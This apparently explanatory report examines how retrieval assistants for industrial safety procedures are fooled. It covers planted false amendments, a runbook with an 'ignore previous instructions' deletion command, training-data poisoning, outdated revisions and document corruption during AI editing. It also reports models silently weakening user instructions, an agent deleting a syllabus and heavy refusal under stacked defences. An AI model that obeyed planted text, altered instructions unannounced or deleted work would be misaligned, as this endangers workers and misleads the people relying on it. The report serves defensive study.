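An attack on the relations in the knowledge graph succeeded on only 22 questions, and attacks designed to get around particular defenses did no better. False values that loosened a requirement succeeded as often as those that tightened it, at 18.1% each across 127 pairs. The assistant's confidence was no guide to accuracy. In a separate run, the model gave its top confidence rating to 134 answers on attacked questions, but only 12% were fully correct.

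False amendments were even more persuasive. These were invented notices that a rule had changed in 2026. One lowered the guard height at a roof edge from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. In all 18 answers, covering three notices and two collections, the assistant presented the false value as current. The 70-document collection contained genuine amendments, but they did not help the assistant recognize the false ones.

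Yet the official success rate for these notices was zero, because the answers still mentioned the original value as the one the amendment had replaced. Ten answers therefore counted as correct and eight as partly correct, even though a builder who followed them would have used the false number. Similarly, if a false bulletin "updated" the vessel's limit at a plant to 9.0 bar, an assistant could quote the approved limit of 8.0 accurately and still tell the worker to use 9.0.

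The experiment used one assistant and one commercial model, and the main collection was far smaller than a plant's library, so the success rates may not apply elsewhere. The false amendments are still a good test for a plant to repeat on a copy of its own documents.

### What the defenses cost

Yingyan He tested three defenses, separately and together, against the attack on the knowledge graph. One ranked passages by their source, using a list of approved files and their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The program gave a trust score of 2 to passages from listed files with matching hashes. It gave −1 to passages it could not trace to the list and left them out of the text sent to the model.

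Another defense removed relations from the graph that conflicted with a table of approved values. The last defense checked each sentence of the finished answer against its cited sources and withheld the answer if any sentence lacked support.

| Defense | Attacker's value replaced the correct one | Refused attacked questions | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
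| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Table of approved values | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Check of the finished answer | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |

All three defenses together reduced the attacker's success to zero, but the assistant refused about 80% of the attacked questions and answered only 17% correctly. A supplier that advertises a zero attack success rate should therefore also have to report the share of ordinary questions its assistant answers correctly. Workers who get a refusal most of the time will look for the safety value elsewhere.

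The table of approved values failed partly because it covered only about half the questions. The false passages also misstated where a rule applied rather than changing its number, so there was often no conflicting number to find. The result is weak evidence of how well exact matching would catch an altered pressure limit.

The provenance filter worked best, but it did not check whether a passage was true, so it would pass a wrong limit that the plant had approved. If someone later edited a listed file, the hash would no longer match and the passage should lose its trusted status, but the experiment did not test this.

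The filter also let some unapproved text reach the model. Yingyan He added a genuine 2026 amendment without putting it on the approved list, then asked 20 questions that depended on it. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the assistant still answered 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list. The model had received the amendment's wording through the knowledge graph's descriptions. Planted text reached the model the same way, and whenever an attack succeeded despite the filter, the answer cited no planted passage.

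A plant therefore has to check a file before indexing it. The thesis recommends limiting the right to add documents to a privileged role and logging each addition. If the plant later finds a false file, deleting its passages may not be enough, because summaries made from it can remain in the index.

### Twelve questions without an attacker

The assistant could confuse versions even when nobody had planted an altered document. Twelve extra questions were about which document a value came from, or whether a rule already applied on 12 September 2026, eighteen days before new amendments were due to take effect. Only the two larger collections contained these amendments.

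With the small collection, the assistant refused six of the twelve questions and answered only one fully correctly. With the 70-document collection, it answered all twelve, six fully correctly and five partly correctly. With 192 documents, it answered five fully correctly and six partly correctly.

In both larger collections, the assistant answered correctly when asked directly whether a provision was in force. It did worse when the date mattered but the question did not mention it. For example, it gave a new rule for blocks with a storey of 18 meters or more as if it already applied. With the largest collection, it cited the new amendment but left out the starting date. It also attributed a limit of 7.5 meters to the 2019 edition, which had the same number, instead of the 2026 table that was replacing it.

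Twelve questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that an assistant handles the dates of real amendments poorly, which makes a false amendment hard for it to reject.

### One false document per question

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker add only one document per question. Like the false building amendments, each document presented the wrong answer as an update to accepted knowledge. The researchers tested four small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100 questions from each of three public sets.

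| Question set | Genuine passages searched | Documents in the full collection | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 2.7 million | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 5.2 million | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 8.8 million | 61–63% |

The searches covered only small samples of the full collections, so a planted document competed with few others. The results also come from single runs. In another test with what appears to be the same setup, success for one model was 71%, 70% and 56% on the three sets, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main test. Lu and colleagues did not test any defenses.

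ToxicRAG also shows that a planted document can rank high in the search results without changing the assistant's answer. On Natural Questions, the older PoisonedRAG method got a planted document to the top of the results for 90% of questions, but produced the attacker's answer for only 30 to 46%. ToxicRAG's documents came first for 47% of questions and changed 86 to 91% of the answers. These rankings also count documents planted for other questions, so they are only a rough guide. Still, plant staff cannot assume that a passage is harmless just because it ranks third or fourth.

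The gap between ToxicRAG's 61 to 91% success rate and the 22% for false building regulations is partly due to scoring. Lu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer had adopted the false claim. The building-regulation test counted an answer as a success only if it gave the false value and left out the correct one. If it had counted every answer that presented the false value as current, all 18 answers to the false amendments would have been successes.

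### A destructive runbook that the model did not follow

Patel and colleagues got the opposite result with a much cruder document. Their assistant used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to find faults in a computer cluster. They gave it a false runbook, or repair guide, containing a command to ignore previous instructions and delete an entire namespace, the section of the cluster that holds an application and its supporting parts.

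The team created four kinds of fault, five times each, with the document filter switched off. The false runbook reached the model in all 20 trials, and the model never recommended the deletion. In the other 80 analyses, the filter was on and blocked the runbook every time.

Twenty trials cannot rule out occasional failures. A model that failed 14% of the time would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time if the trials were independent. These trials were not fully independent, because they used the same runbook and repeated the same four faults.

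### Why believable claims may be harder to reject

Together, the results suggest that a believable false statement is more dangerous than an obviously destructive order. Patel and colleagues call their runbook "loudly worded" and expect a quieter version to get past their filter, but they did not test whether the model would follow it.

But the experiments differ in too many ways to prove the point. The model in TriFleetRCA was larger than those in ToxicRAG. It was choosing a repair rather than answering a factual question, and it could see live logs that pointed to the real fault. Any of these differences could have helped it resist.

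*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested one filter on several kinds of alteration. The filter caught every planted command and 53% of added contradictions, but only 20% of subtle changes, such as misleading qualifications, and none of the swapped names or numbers. Each figure comes from about 15 altered samples. The filter looked for signs such as phrases that override instructions and sentences that contradict each other, and changing 8.0 to 9.0 produces neither. This is good evidence that believable changes are harder for such a filter to find, though the experiment did not measure which changes the language model believed.

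Another explanation is that a model resists false claims that it can check. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave false technical write-ups to AI agents working on computer security problems. The agents tended to reject a claim when the program code in front of them contradicted it, but tended to accept it when it concerned an outside component they could not inspect. In tests where no competing source was available, Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in every case. A newer version of Claude rejected some, but not all, of the claims that an older version had accepted.

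This could also explain TriFleetRCA, where the logs gave the model a reason to doubt the runbook. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving one model an obvious and a subtle version of the same false step, each with and without the logs. Under either explanation, a limit of 9.0 bar for the vessel is hard to judge unless the assistant has an independent record to check it against.

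### Filtering and comparing retrieved passages

The changes a filter catches depend on the kind of document. Giri and colleagues repeated their test on 40 rules for writing secure software, and this time the filter caught 7 of 12 swapped names or values. Changing one rule had made it inconsistent with others, which the filter could detect. But it also flagged 17 unaltered samples and missed every subtle change and every added contradiction. Checking took about 15 seconds per question, which would annoy a worker waiting to be told a limit but be acceptable when adding a manual to the library.

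Standard filters that look for passages unlike the rest of the library missed many of the rules that Solanki and colleagues planted. Their own filter kept all the planted rules from reaching the model, but they had designed it around a pattern those rules shared, so an attacker who avoided the pattern might get past it.

Other defenses compare passages. RobustRAG, one of the best known, has the model answer from each passage separately and combines the answers, so that a few bad passages cannot determine the result. Xu and colleagues report that, up to a set amount of corruption, the method could guarantee correct answers for 69 to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test and 31 to 38% in an open-ended one.

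The guarantee holds only if good evidence outweighs bad. A plant may have only one approved passage that gives the vessel's limit, so two planted passages could outnumber it. An edited limit copied into a checklist and a training sheet could have the same effect, so the assistant should count independent records rather than passages.

Labeling passages by credibility is another option. Yingyan He describes an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which labels cut the success rate of an attack on a knowledge graph from 89.2% to 45.7%. The model still received the suspect passages and often relied on them, so labeling is weaker protection than keeping an unapproved file out of the library.

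### Poisoned training data

An attacker can alter a model's training text instead of the document library, which can change the answers the model gives before it consults any documents. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors but did as well as unaltered models on standard medical tests.

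*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how many documents such an attack needs. It found that 250 were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The documents taught each model to produce gibberish when it saw a certain phrase, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model give a false pressure limit.

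Altered training data poses little risk to a plant's own limits if the plant buys a general model and lets it search the plant's documents, because those limits rarely appear in public training text. The risk is greater if the plant trains a model further on its own procedures. The model could then learn an altered limit of 9.0, and deleting the bad file would not remove it from the model. Even after someone corrected the procedure to 8.0, the model might treat the correct number as the anomaly.

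A plant that trains a model on its own documents should use only current controlled documents and keep a list of the files and revisions it used. Even then, a legitimate change to a limit would leave the model out of date until the plant trained it again. It is safer to teach the model the plant's vocabulary and equipment, and have it look up every safety value in the current procedure.

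## Superseded revisions that an assistant presents as current

An assistant that looks up every safety value in the current procedure must first identify the current revision. Plants have good reason to keep old revisions, since an investigator may need to know which limit applied on the day of an accident. But if the search index includes them, the assistant can quote a genuine, approved document accurately and still give the wrong limit. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that a single outdated document made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandon 74 of 83 medical answers that it had got right on its own.

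### Why both revisions get nearly the same score

In the hypothetical vessel's procedure, revision 6 gives the outdated limit of 9.0 bar, which dates from when the vessel had an 11-bar relief valve, and revision 7 gives the current limit of 8.0 bar. The two passages are otherwise identical.

Let q be the vector of the worker's question, and a and b the vectors of the passages from revisions 7 and 6. If all three have length 1, the two cosine similarities differ by:

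q · a − q · b = q · (a − b)

The vector a − b reflects only the change from 9.0 to 8.0, and the question "How high may the pressure go?" contains neither number. The two revisions' scores for this question therefore usually differ only slightly, and either revision may rank higher.

Numbers in the question help surprisingly little. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models, the programs that produce these vectors. For one question, about who owned over 15% of a company, the models had to match the question to a sentence about a 20% stake rather than an otherwise identical one about a 5% stake. The models chose correctly 54% of the time across all number formats, and 51.5% of the time for numbers with one decimal place, such as 8.0 and 9.0. Guessing would give 50%. The vessel question is harder because it includes no threshold for comparison.

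Similarity scores also don't distinguish contradictions from repetitions. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.80 for pairs of duplicate statements and 0.81 for pairs that contradicted each other. A program that deletes near-identical passages from an index could therefore remove the passage with 8.0 and keep the one with 9.0.

### Revision number, approval date and effective date

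A revision number gives a version's place in the order of issue. The approval date is the day the responsible manager signed it, and the effective date is the day workers must start using it. These can point to different limits. Suppose the plant has decided to go back to an 11-bar valve during a shutdown in March 2027:

| Revision | Maximum pressure | Approved | In effect | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
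| 6 | 9.0 bar | 2022 | 2022 to 2024 | 11 bar |
| 7 | 8.0 bar | 2024 | 2024 to February 2027 | 10 bar |
| 8 | 9.0 bar | 2026 | From March 2027 | 11 bar |

The correct value in December 2026 is 8.0 bar. Revision 8 has the highest revision number and the latest approval date, but it has not yet taken effect. An assistant that picks the newest revision will halve the safety margin three months before the new valve arrives. The assistant for British building regulations made the same kind of mistake when it applied an amendment before it took effect.

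A document's date does not show how long its contents stay valid. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the example of a 2018 document containing a fact that remains true until 2022. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) calls a preference for newer documents "a soft ranking adjustment" and supersession "a hard validity constraint". A preference for newer files would rank revision 7 above revision 6, but it would rank revision 8 above both.

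### How outdated documents overturn correct answers

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases of changed official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked models a question about each case without a document. If a model gave the current answer, they asked again with a short statement of the old guidance. They then counted how often the model no longer gave the current answer.

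Without any instruction about the document, the old guidance overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models. The rates rose to 66% and 75% with the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". Models also followed the document more often under the strict prompts in ClashEval.

GPT-5.5 did better outside medicine. In small samples, old documents overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

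Following a document is useful when it is current. Six open models that received up-to-date medical guidance gave the current answer to at least 86 of 87 questions. To test whether models' trust in a document depended on its still being valid, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which they knew when the old guidance had expired. They showed four models the same old document twice, changing only the question's date from before the expiry to after it.

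A model that judged validity perfectly would give the old answer before the expiry and the new one afterwards. The table shows how much the share of old answers fell between the two dates. A score of 1.00 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
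| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The larger models applied an expiry date almost perfectly when the prompt gave one. When the prompt gave dates but no expiry date, they had to rely on information from training that the guidance had changed, and they rarely used it. Training can't provide the date when one plant replaced revision 6 with revision 7, so the document system has to supply it.

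A model may recognize guidance as outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When the prompt told it to follow the document, it no longer gave the current answer on 35 of 53 questions.

The researchers also tried to keep old documents from reaching the model. They ranked each document by this score:

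0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text announces that it replaces something

The ranking scores recency from 0 for the oldest year to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document. For the vessel, it would fail even with correct approval dates. Revisions 6, 7 and 8 would have recency values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so revision 8 would gain 0.25 points over revision 7. Because their similarity scores are almost equal, revision 8 would rank first, and the assistant would receive the 9.0 bar value too early.

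### VersionRAG's graph of versions

An index can also record versions explicitly. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph that links each document to its versions in order, and each version to its own passages. When a user asks about version 2.5 of a program, a language model extracts the document's name and version from the question. The system then searches only the passages with those labels.

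The graph also has entries for the changes between neighboring versions. These help when no page describes a change. Revision 6 gives a limit of 9.0 bar and revision 7 gives 8.0 bar, but a worker who asks when the limit fell may find no passage that answers the question. VersionRAG compares the versions in advance and stores a description of what changed.

The latest version of the paper reports tests on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended British Acts. The ranges below cover four language models.

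| System | Correct on software | Correct on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| VersionRAG without change entries | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| Full VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

Most of the improvement came from labeling the passages. With one of the models, a filter on document and version, without any graph, reached 85.5% on the software questions, compared with 94.4% for the full system. A plant could therefore gain much of the benefit by adding reliable labels to an ordinary index.

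VersionRAG could still retrieve a superseded limit for the vessel question. It filters by version only if the question names one, and a worker who asks how high the pressure may go will not mention revision 7. VersionRAG then searches all versions, much as ordinary RAG does. The change entries might also miss the new limit, because the program discards edits that affect only digits or punctuation, such as replacing 9.0 with 8.0, before a model describes the differences between two versions. A plant that adopts VersionRAG should turn off the filter that discards these edits.

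Stuhlmann and colleagues leave the question of when a law is in force to later work. They also assume that each document has a single sequence of versions, but real versions can run in parallel. For example, the developers of the programming language Python released versions 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 on the same day because they were maintaining both 3.8 and 3.9.

### A concrete grade that changed twice

Sometimes an amendment replaces only one clause of a document. Chakraborty and Guha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph RAG*, illustrate this with sample documents for building an underground station. The 2020 contract requires Grade 25 concrete for permanent structures. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and requires the stronger Grade 30 for underground structures. A 2024 addendum replaces the clause again, requiring Grade 40 for the station's main structure but letting separate retaining walls remain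 at Grade 30.

A search for the station's concrete grade matches all three documents. The proposed system links each new clause to the one it supersedes, and follows these links until it reaches Grade 40. Sorting by date would also find Grade 40, but keeping only the newest document would lose rules that still apply, such as the 14-day curing time in the 2020 contract.

The 2022 amendment in the sample documents also leaves a gap, because it deleted the Grade 25 rule for all structures but replaced it only for underground ones. If a builder asks about a wall above ground, a search may return Grade 25, although no current clause gives a grade. An assistant should report this gap instead of giving the deleted value.

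In a test on 20 questions about US federal regulations, the linked system correctly answered 19 and ordinary RAG correctly answered five. This is weak evidence about superseded limits, because the sample is small and the researchers chose the regulations mainly for their nested sections and cross-references.

### Revoked records in agent memory

Marking a revision as superseded does little good if the search doesn't take the mark into account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store facts for AI agents to use in later tasks, giving each system a revoked policy and its replacement. In one of nine scenarios, the revoked policy allowed a software release with a single reviewer's approval, which the new policy did not allow.

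Two of the systems returned the revoked policy along with its mark, one of them only after the researchers turned off a default filter. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The agents received only the policies' text, without the mark, and chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). They chose it in 81% of trials when the prompt had no safety rule and 13% when it had one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways.

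Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts lowered the overall rate only to 37%, because the text did not show which fact was superseded. When the search left out records marked as revoked, the agents never chose the unsafe action in another 1,620 trials.

That filter depends on accurate marks. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as ordinary text and left the systems to notice the change, the best system marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios, and three systems never did. A plant should therefore take a revision's status from its document control system rather than ask a language model to infer it.

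### Choosing the revision for one vessel on one day

Storing every revision helps only if the index can tell which one applies to a particular piece of equipment today. A revision applies if it covers that equipment and:

effective date ≤ today < end date

A revision number alone does not show which equipment the revision covers. A release note from Volian (2026), which makes software for managing nuclear procedures, describes a case from the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Staff can approve revision 1.0 of a procedure for Unit 3 and then approve the same revision separately for Unit 4. Until they approve it for Unit 4, revision 1.0 is valid only for Unit 3.

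The index should treat the date condition as a strict requirement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that instead lowers a passage's score once its validity period has ended. On artificial policy documents, the system reduced outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%, but an expired passage can still rank first if its other scores are high. By default, the system also halves a passage's freshness score every 30 days, so a two-year-old limit that is still in force would score almost zero for freshness.

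Effective dates may be hard to obtain. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that regulations often state their effective periods in metadata or standard phrases, but that other documents may not follow any such convention. In a manual, the effective date may appear only on the cover page, and the indexing program can separate it from the passage that gives the limit.

### Does document control already solve this?

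A plant with good document control can prevent many errors by connecting its assistant only to the controlled library, which might seem to make other precautions unnecessary. US nuclear inspectors already verify that plants have controls for reviewing, approving and periodically updating procedures, according to the NRC, and OSHA's rule requires chemical plants to keep theirs current. These controls are a strong reason not to let an assistant search shared folders.

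But document control does not reach every copy. Workers print procedures, contractors save them on laptops, and engineers attach them to emails. An American Nuclear Society standard warns users to make sure their copies are the latest issue. The search index is also a copy, so if document control withdraws revision 6, passages from that revision stay in the index until someone removes them.

Temporary changes can cause errors both while they apply and after they expire. Suppose an engineer lowers the vessel's limit from 8.0 to 7.0 bar for two weeks while a faulty gauge awaits repair, and issues the change as a separate notice. During those two weeks, an assistant that searches only the procedure will answer 8.0, which is too high. Afterwards, an assistant that prefers the newest document will still answer 7.0. That error is on the safe side, but if the notice had temporarily raised the limit,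 the same error would give a dangerously high value.

Blocking old values from coming back is only a partial solution. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests a memory system with and without a "no-resurrect guard". Such a guard helps when a program rereads an old file by mistake, but it could also block the legitimate return to 8.0 after the repair. The notice therefore needs an end date that the index can apply.

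Finally, the equipment may not match the current revision. Equinor's platforms can have valves that suit only an older way of working, and the vessel could have the same problem in March 2027. Revision 8 takes effect that month because the plant expects to have fitted the 11-bar valve by then. If the shutdown slips to May and nobody changes the effective date, the controlled library will give a limit of 9.0 bar for a vessel that still has a 10-bar valve. The revision number, approval and dates will all be in order, and only the maintenance record or the valve's nameplate will show that the limit does not yet apply.

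## DELEGATE-52: errors that models introduce when they edit documents

Each revision of a procedure starts as an edit of the previous one, and a plant may give that work to a language model. An engineer might ask the model to move the vessel's procedure into a new template, translate it, or merge it with the procedure for a neighboring vessel. None of these edits should change the limit of 8.0 bar. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well 19 language models preserve documents during long series of edits. Microsoft Research released their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. After 20 consecutive edits, three of the leading models at the time had lost or damaged a quarter of the content on average.

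### Edits that should cancel out

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks, and some files that cover the same subject but are not needed for the tasks.

Grading an edited document normally requires someone to prepare a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every instruction with one that reverses it. In one environment, the document is a non-profit's accounting ledger. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error from one of the two steps.

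Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and each round trip started from the result of the previous one. The score, from 0 to 100%, measures how similar the model's latest version is to the original document.

### Why 800 grams of butter matters and 0.2 kilograms does not

Each field has its own scoring program, which converts the documents into structured data before comparing them. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units (40% of the score), the cooking steps (40%) and the tips (20%).

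The program lowers the score sharply if a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, but leaves it unchanged if the model writes 0.2 kg, which is the same quantity. A comparison of characters would penalize the harmless change more, because "200 g" and "800 g" differ in one character while "200 g" and "0.2 kg" differ in several. Likewise, rewriting the pressure vessel's 8.0 bar as 800 kPa would be harmless, but changing it to 9.0 bar would not.

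The score still describes the document as a whole. When the researchers checked their scoring programs, they required that removing one of N parts lower the score by at least 1/N. A procedure with 100 parts could therefore lose one and still score 99%. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field once its score reaches 98%, so a procedure could meet that standard with a wrong pressure limit in it. A plant needs a stricter test that fails if any safety value has changed.

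Asking a model whether two versions mean the same thing is a poor substitute. When GPT-5.4 rated pairs of documents for equivalence, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores among pairs of similar length. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked alike but contained serious errors. However, they gave one overall rating per pair, and might do better if they compared the numbers one by one.

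### Scores after 20 edits

The last two columns show how many test runs had at least one large failure, which the researchers define as a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Large failure within 2 edits | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
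| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

These scores date from early 2026, and the developers have since released newer models. On average, the 19 models lost about half the content. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models that scored well after one round trip of two edits could score much lower later. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

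Scores fell further on longer documents. In a separate test on five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words). Many procedure manuals are longer than that. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although the difference was only 0.4 points after the first two edits. An engineer who wants one procedure edited should therefore give the model only that procedure, in short sections.

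In the main test, the models wrote out every edited file in full. The researchers also gave four GPT models a basic tool harness, a program that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four scored lower with the harness, by an average of 6 points, and GPT-5.4 fell to 68.3%. The models had to read two to five times as much text when they used the tools, which may have contributed to the errors.

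### Large failures and believable ones

Large failures caused about 80% of the total loss for GPT-5.4 and a higher share for every other model. Between these failures, many round trips were nearly perfect. A reviewer who finds no mistakes in the first few edited procedures has therefore learned little about whether the next one is correct.

A change from 8.0 to 9.0 bar affects one value in a long document, so it would hardly count as a large failure. It would be among the small losses that make up the remaining fifth or less. The benchmark's averages therefore give only a rough idea of how often a model makes a plausible but wrong edit. People are more likely to notice a large failure, though it can also consist of many wrong values that each look normal.

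To separate missing content from altered content, Laban and colleagues counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after editing. They could do this in 38 of the fields. Missing items accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss for the weakest models. For the two Claude models they accounted for only 22 to 27%, and the rest came from items that were still there but wrong. A second method, labeling individual failures by type, showed a smaller difference between models. Deletions made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

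People often notice a deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a Claude agent deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. If an editing model deletes the vessel's pressure limit, a worker may notice the gap and ask an engineer, whereas a wrong limit leaves no gap to notice.

### Reformatting, translating and merging a manual

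DELEGATE-52 contains no industrial operating procedures. Recipes are perhaps the closest in form, since they have quantities, ordered steps and advice. The results can suggest which kinds of edits to industrial procedures need the most care, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate for any of them.

**Reformatting** may be safer for tables than for prose. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, repetitive documents with many numbers and symbols lost somewhat less content than documents in ordinary language. A table of limits might therefore survive a new template better than the paragraph explaining when each limit applies. DELEGATE-52 uses only plain text, so it does not cover the added difficulty of file formats. *DocOps* (2026) tested AI agents on documents in their original file formats and found that the agents repeatedly failed to preserve the structure or check the meaning, especially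 in longer tasks. If a table in the vessel's procedure loses a row heading, the 8.0 may still be correct, but the reader can no longer tell what it limits.

**Translation** can require changes to correct numbers. A plant in the United States might need the vessel's limit in pounds per square inch, so the model should convert 8.0 bar to 116 psi. If it writes 131 psi, it has raised the limit to 9.0 bar. A reviewer can't find this error by searching the new version for "8.0" and has to convert the figure back to bar. Number formats can also be misread, since "1.000" means one thousand in German and one in English. DELEGATE-52 includes comparable conversions, such as changing a ledger's amounts to euros.

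GPT-5.2 scored lower on tasks that involved merging or splitting documents, sorting items into categories, or knowing a file format. The correlations between task type and score were weak, at most 0.08 in size, so the type of task explains little of the difference in scores between edits. Average scores for a single round trip fell from 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for tasks with five.

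Suppose a model merges the procedures for our vessel, which has a limit of 8.0 bar, and a neighboring vessel, which has a limit of 9.0 bar. If it swaps the two limits, every number from the originals is still present, so someone approving the redraft by comparing lists of numbers and units would find that they match. To catch this kind of error, the list must also name the equipment and the condition that each value belongs to.

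### How artificial is the test?

For a single job, the scores after two edits are a better guide than those after 20, because a plant would not translate a procedure into Norwegian and back ten times. The leading models scored between 94 and 97% after two edits, and some of the loss came from the reverse edit, which a plant would not need. Even so, GPT-5.4 had a large failure within those two edits in about one run in seven. Over many years, a procedure may also go through 20 real edits, each starting from the last revision.

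Round trips can also overstate a model's ability. A model that carries out only the easy part of an instruction has less to undo, and one that returns the document unchanged would get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check 12,409 edits for this problem. It judged that the models had attempted about 94% of the edits but had only partly completed 17%, so the scores may be slightly too high.

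The tool harness drew more criticism. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the developer Simon Willison argued that reading a whole file and writing it back was "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding assistants have commands that replace or insert a short piece of text without changing the rest of the file. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that tools do not help. The harness had no dedicated command for such replacements, though it did allow them through Python, and GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits.

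Others in the Hacker News discussion were less sure that better tools would solve the problem. A developer of coding tools doubted that replacing short passages was more accurate than rewriting a file. Another commenter said that most people use ordinary chat programs and have never set up a harness. An engineer who pastes a procedure into a chat window and asks for a cleaner version is using the model much as the benchmark does. Participants also noted that the study had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether a technical writer would have done better.

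The researchers later described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of overall model capability. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they wrote that current commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work and using tools made for a particular field. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of the improvement, and Microsoft sells such systems.

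### Newer models

Scores have risen quickly but unevenly. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5%. In between, GPT-4.1 scored 49.5% in April 2025, and GPT-5 scored slightly lower in August. There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 results yet for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. They may do much better, but a plant would have to test them on its own documents to find out.

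Newer models can still change what a user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 ordinary business assignments, such as writing up negotiated payment terms. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The rate for the other 13 models together was 5.8%. These models were drafting new text, so the rates do not show how well they preserve an existing document. But an engineer who tells a model to write an unusual limit into a procedure could get a more conventional one without being told of the change.

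Models also tend to edit more than necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small errors into 400 working Python programs and asked models to repair them. One program needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same tests as the minimal repair. Asking models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced the average unnecessary change by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale where 0 means the smallest repair, and slightly increased the number of successful repairs. A similar instruction is easy to add when a model edits a procedure, but the models in this study still changed too much when given one.

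### A reviewed list of changes

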